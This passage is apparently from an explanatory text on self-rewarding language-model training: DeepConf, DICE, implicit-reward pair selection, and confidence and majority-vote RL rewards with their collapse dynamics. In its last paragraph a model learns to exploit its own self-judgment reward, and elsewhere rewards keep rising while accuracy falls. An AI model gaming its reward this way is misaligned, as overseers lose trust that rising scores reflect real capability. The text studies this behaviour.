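DeepConf can also save computation. The model first writes 16 complete solutions to a problem, which set a confidence threshold for that problem. It then abandons any new solution whose confidence drops below the threshold. With GPT-OSS 120B on AIME 2025, another mathematics competition, this cut the number of tokens by 85%, while accuracy rose from 97.1% to 97.9%. Some of the saving came from a separate rule that stops sampling once 95% of the weighted vote agrees.

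The threshold comes from the same model's other solutions to the same problem, so a general rise in confidence doesn't make it obsolete, as it would a fixed cutoff of 0.95. But the threshold can't help if the model is more confident in its wrong solutions than in its right ones.

### Preference data from implicit rewards

A tuned model's scores can also replace raters in further training. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, propose a method called DICE. It starts from a DPO-tuned model and repeats four steps:

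1. The model writes 16 responses to each prompt.
2. The implicit reward scores the responses, minus a penalty for length.
3. The highest-scoring response becomes the preferred one in a new pair, and the lowest-scoring one becomes the rejected one.
4. DPO trains the model on the new pairs, mixed with some of the original preference data. The model from before this round serves as the reference model.

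The preferred responses averaged 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones without the length penalty, and 21 characters shorter with it. Likelihood tends to favor short responses, but this implicit reward favored long ones, perhaps because the original preference data did.

Chen and colleagues measured how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the tuned model's responses to its own, adjusted for length:

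| Starting model | Before DICE | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 12.7% | 19.0% | 20.7% | 14.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, DPO-tuned | 18.2% | 25.1% | 27.6% | 20.6% |

Two rounds helped both models, but the third undid most of the gain. The Llama model also got worse in the third round when it labeled its responses by grading them in words, so the implicit reward may not be the cause. Chen and colleagues suspect that using the same prompts in every round contributed. They also warn that a badly trained implicit reward could make the process collapse, but they didn't test this.

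These win rates measure a model judge's preferences, not correctness. In a separate test on 500 pairs of Zephyr's responses, the implicit reward matched GPT-4o's preferences 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for an explicit reward model trained on the same data. The implicit reward therefore seems good at predicting which of the model's own responses a model judge will prefer, but the test doesn't show whether it scores correct responses higher.

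The formula for the optimum of preference tuning shows what this kind of training would do in a simple case. Let $\pi_0$ be the original reference model and $\pi_1$ the tuned one. If $\pi_1$ becomes the new reference model and its implicit reward becomes the reward, with the same $\beta$, then the next model is

$$\pi_2(y \mid x) \propto \pi_1(y \mid x)\,\frac{\pi_1(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

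A second round of training repeats the change that the first round made. In the earlier example, tuning halved the probability of the arthritis myth to 0.04 and tripled that of the correct answer to 0.039. Another round would change these to 0.02 and 0.117, before rescaling. If raters had favored the myth, the next round would have amplified it instead. DICE differs from this simple case because it penalizes length, uses only the best and worst responses, and mixes in original data. The amplification of factual errors is therefore a theoretical prediction that Chen and colleagues' experiments don't test.

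### Choosing which preference pairs to train on

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, use the implicit reward to select existing preference pairs but keep the original labels. For each pair, they subtract the rejected response's reward from the preferred response's. They then train on the pairs with the smallest gaps.

One argument for training on preference pairs with a small gap between the two responses' implicit DPO rewards is that the scoring model finds these pairs difficult, so there is more to learn from them. The slope of the DPO loss supports this, because a pair has less effect on training as its gap grows. Across four preference datasets, training on the 10% of pairs selected this way matched or beat training on all of them in more than 67.5% of cases.

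Their method ranks pairs by the signed gap, so it first selects those where the implicit reward most strongly contradicts the label. Such pairs may make up most or all of the selection. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, the implicit reward disagreed with the label on about 35% of new UltraFeedback pairs. If the scoring model disagreed equally often here, the lowest tenth would contain only such pairs. Yet the argument about difficulty assumes that the gaps are zero or positive.

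Selection is less likely than DICE to reinforce the implicit reward's mistakes, because it keeps the original label whenever the two disagree. But it could concentrate the raters' mistakes. If a rater preferred the knuckle myth and the implicit reward favored the correct answer, the pair would have a negative gap and a good chance of being selected. The reported comparisons concern reward models and preference tuning in general, so they don't show how often this happens with factual errors.

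### Rewarding a model for its own confidence

Since 2025, researchers have also trained models with reinforcement learning using only the models' own confidence as the reward, without correct answers to check against. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) rewards a model for low entropy and reports that its accuracy rises along with its confidence. A related method, Intuitor, rewards token distributions that are far from uniform. Another, test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), samples several answers and rewards those that match the most common one.

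*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares five such rewards. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on three sets of competition problems. With the majority-vote reward, the model at first matched or outperformed one trained on the correct answers. Then its accuracy fell while the reward kept rising.

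All five rewards eventually failed under nearly every setting that He and colleagues tried, but in different ways:

| Reward | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Probability of the whole response | Responses became too short |
| Average log-probability per token | Responses became repetitive |
| Low entropy at each token | Responses became repetitive |
| Intuitor's reward | Accuracy declined slowly |
| Agreement with the majority | Accuracy declined slowly |

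Likelihood is biased towards short text, so using it as a training reward encourages a model to write less. Averaging over tokens removes that incentive but encourages repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict and raises the average. Both failures have been demonstrated in training. Even with its most stable settings, the majority-vote reward led to collapse after about 1,000 training steps.

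### The feedback loop

Training on majority votes repeats the same steps:

1. The model answers a question several times.
2. The most common answer becomes the provisional correct answer.
3. Answers that match it earn a reward of 1, and the others earn 0.
4. Training raises the probability of the rewarded answers.
5. The next set of answers agrees more, so the average reward rises.

No step checks whether the most common answer is right. Let $p$ be its probability. If each round of training reached the optimum, with the previous round's model as the reference model, the probability would become

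$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

With $\beta$ at 1, each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by 2.7. For an easy question that starts at 0.90 and a hard one that starts at 0.40, the probabilities would be:

| | Start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.998 |
| Hard question | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.97 |

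The model's confidence in both answers rises to near certainty, although it has learned nothing new about either. Low confidence on the hard question was a clear warning at first, but most of that warning has disappeared. Real training takes smaller steps, but He and colleagues prove that it reaches the same result if the majority answer stays the same and every step makes that answer more probable.

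This can still improve accuracy for a while, because always giving the model's most common answer is often more accurate than sampling. But the loop by itself can't correct a majority that starts out wrong. When He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, its most common answer changed between right and wrong on only three. On the other 22, training just made the model more certain of its original answer.

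Early gains in accuracy don't prove that the model's confident answers to the training problems were correct. He et al. trained on 32 problems where the majority answer was almost always wrong, and accuracy on other problems still rose. One explanation they cite is that the model first learns the expected answer format. However, *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* reports that random rewards were not competitive with confidence rewards, so some information in the reward probably matters.

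Zenn and Geiping similarly suggest that a model may need to be accurate enough before it can improve by training on its own probabilities. They infer this from the stronger link between probability and correctness where accuracy is higher, not from a training experiment.

### Why more training problems can make it worse

If each question only moved towards its own majority answer, accuracy would rise or fall to the accuracy of the initial vote and then level off, not collapse. He et al. found that over 600 steps, training was stable on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more. The results for 32 and 512 problems each held in all three repetitions.

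*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) attributes this to the parameters that problems share. If a model slightly favors one number as an answer to everything, each problem on which that number wins the vote strengthens the shared preference. A parameter that affects only one problem gets a signal from that problem alone, so it learns more slowly when there are more problems. The shared preference then has more time to grow before the model settles on a separate answer to each problem.

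In Ding's simplest model, every problem has two possible answers, and different problems initially favor different ones. The model samples three answers per problem. If $p$ is the probability of an answer, training pushes it up or down at a rate of

$$F(p) = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

The rate is positive above 0.5 and negative below it, so each problem moves towards its majority answer. It reaches its largest value, $F^* \approx 0.096$, at a probability of about 0.79. A shared preference can grow only while problems are less certain than this. Collapse becomes likely once the number of problems exceeds roughly

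$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \ln\bigl(F^*/F(p)\bigr)}$$

Here $\delta$ is the size of the initial shared preference and $\lambda$ measures how strongly it affects each problem. With invented values of 0.01 for $\delta$ and 0.1 for $\lambda$, a model that starts at a probability of 0.62 can train on about 870 problems before it collapses. Doubling $\lambda$ reduces the number of problems to about 220. Starting at 0.75 instead of 0.62 raises the number to nearly 18,000.

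Simulations confirmed these predictions. In a small Transformer, the type of network that language models use, removing the shared direction prevented collapse entirely and restoring it brought the collapse back. That is good evidence for the mechanism, but the theory was no better at predicting which runs would collapse than assuming they all would. Ding also tried rewarding the model for using a wider range of answers, but the collapse moved to another shared direction and accuracy still suffered.

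In larger models, factors other than initial confidence also matter. He et al. trained Llama 3.1 8B and its supervised fine-tuned Tülu 3 version in the same way. The base model failed by step 40, while the fine-tuned version improved at first and collapsed later. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with correct answers.

A reward based on checking answers may be more reliable than one based on likelihood. He and colleagues compared the two on a puzzle where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, which is much easier to check than to solve. Rewarding the model according to its judgments of its own solutions led to higher accuracy than rewarding average log-probability in both models tested. The judgments became less reliable around step 200 as the model learned to exploit them, but they recovered, and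 the share of correct solutions kept rising. The smaller base model succeeded with only one of two wordings of the checking prompt, while its instruction-tuned version succeeded with both.
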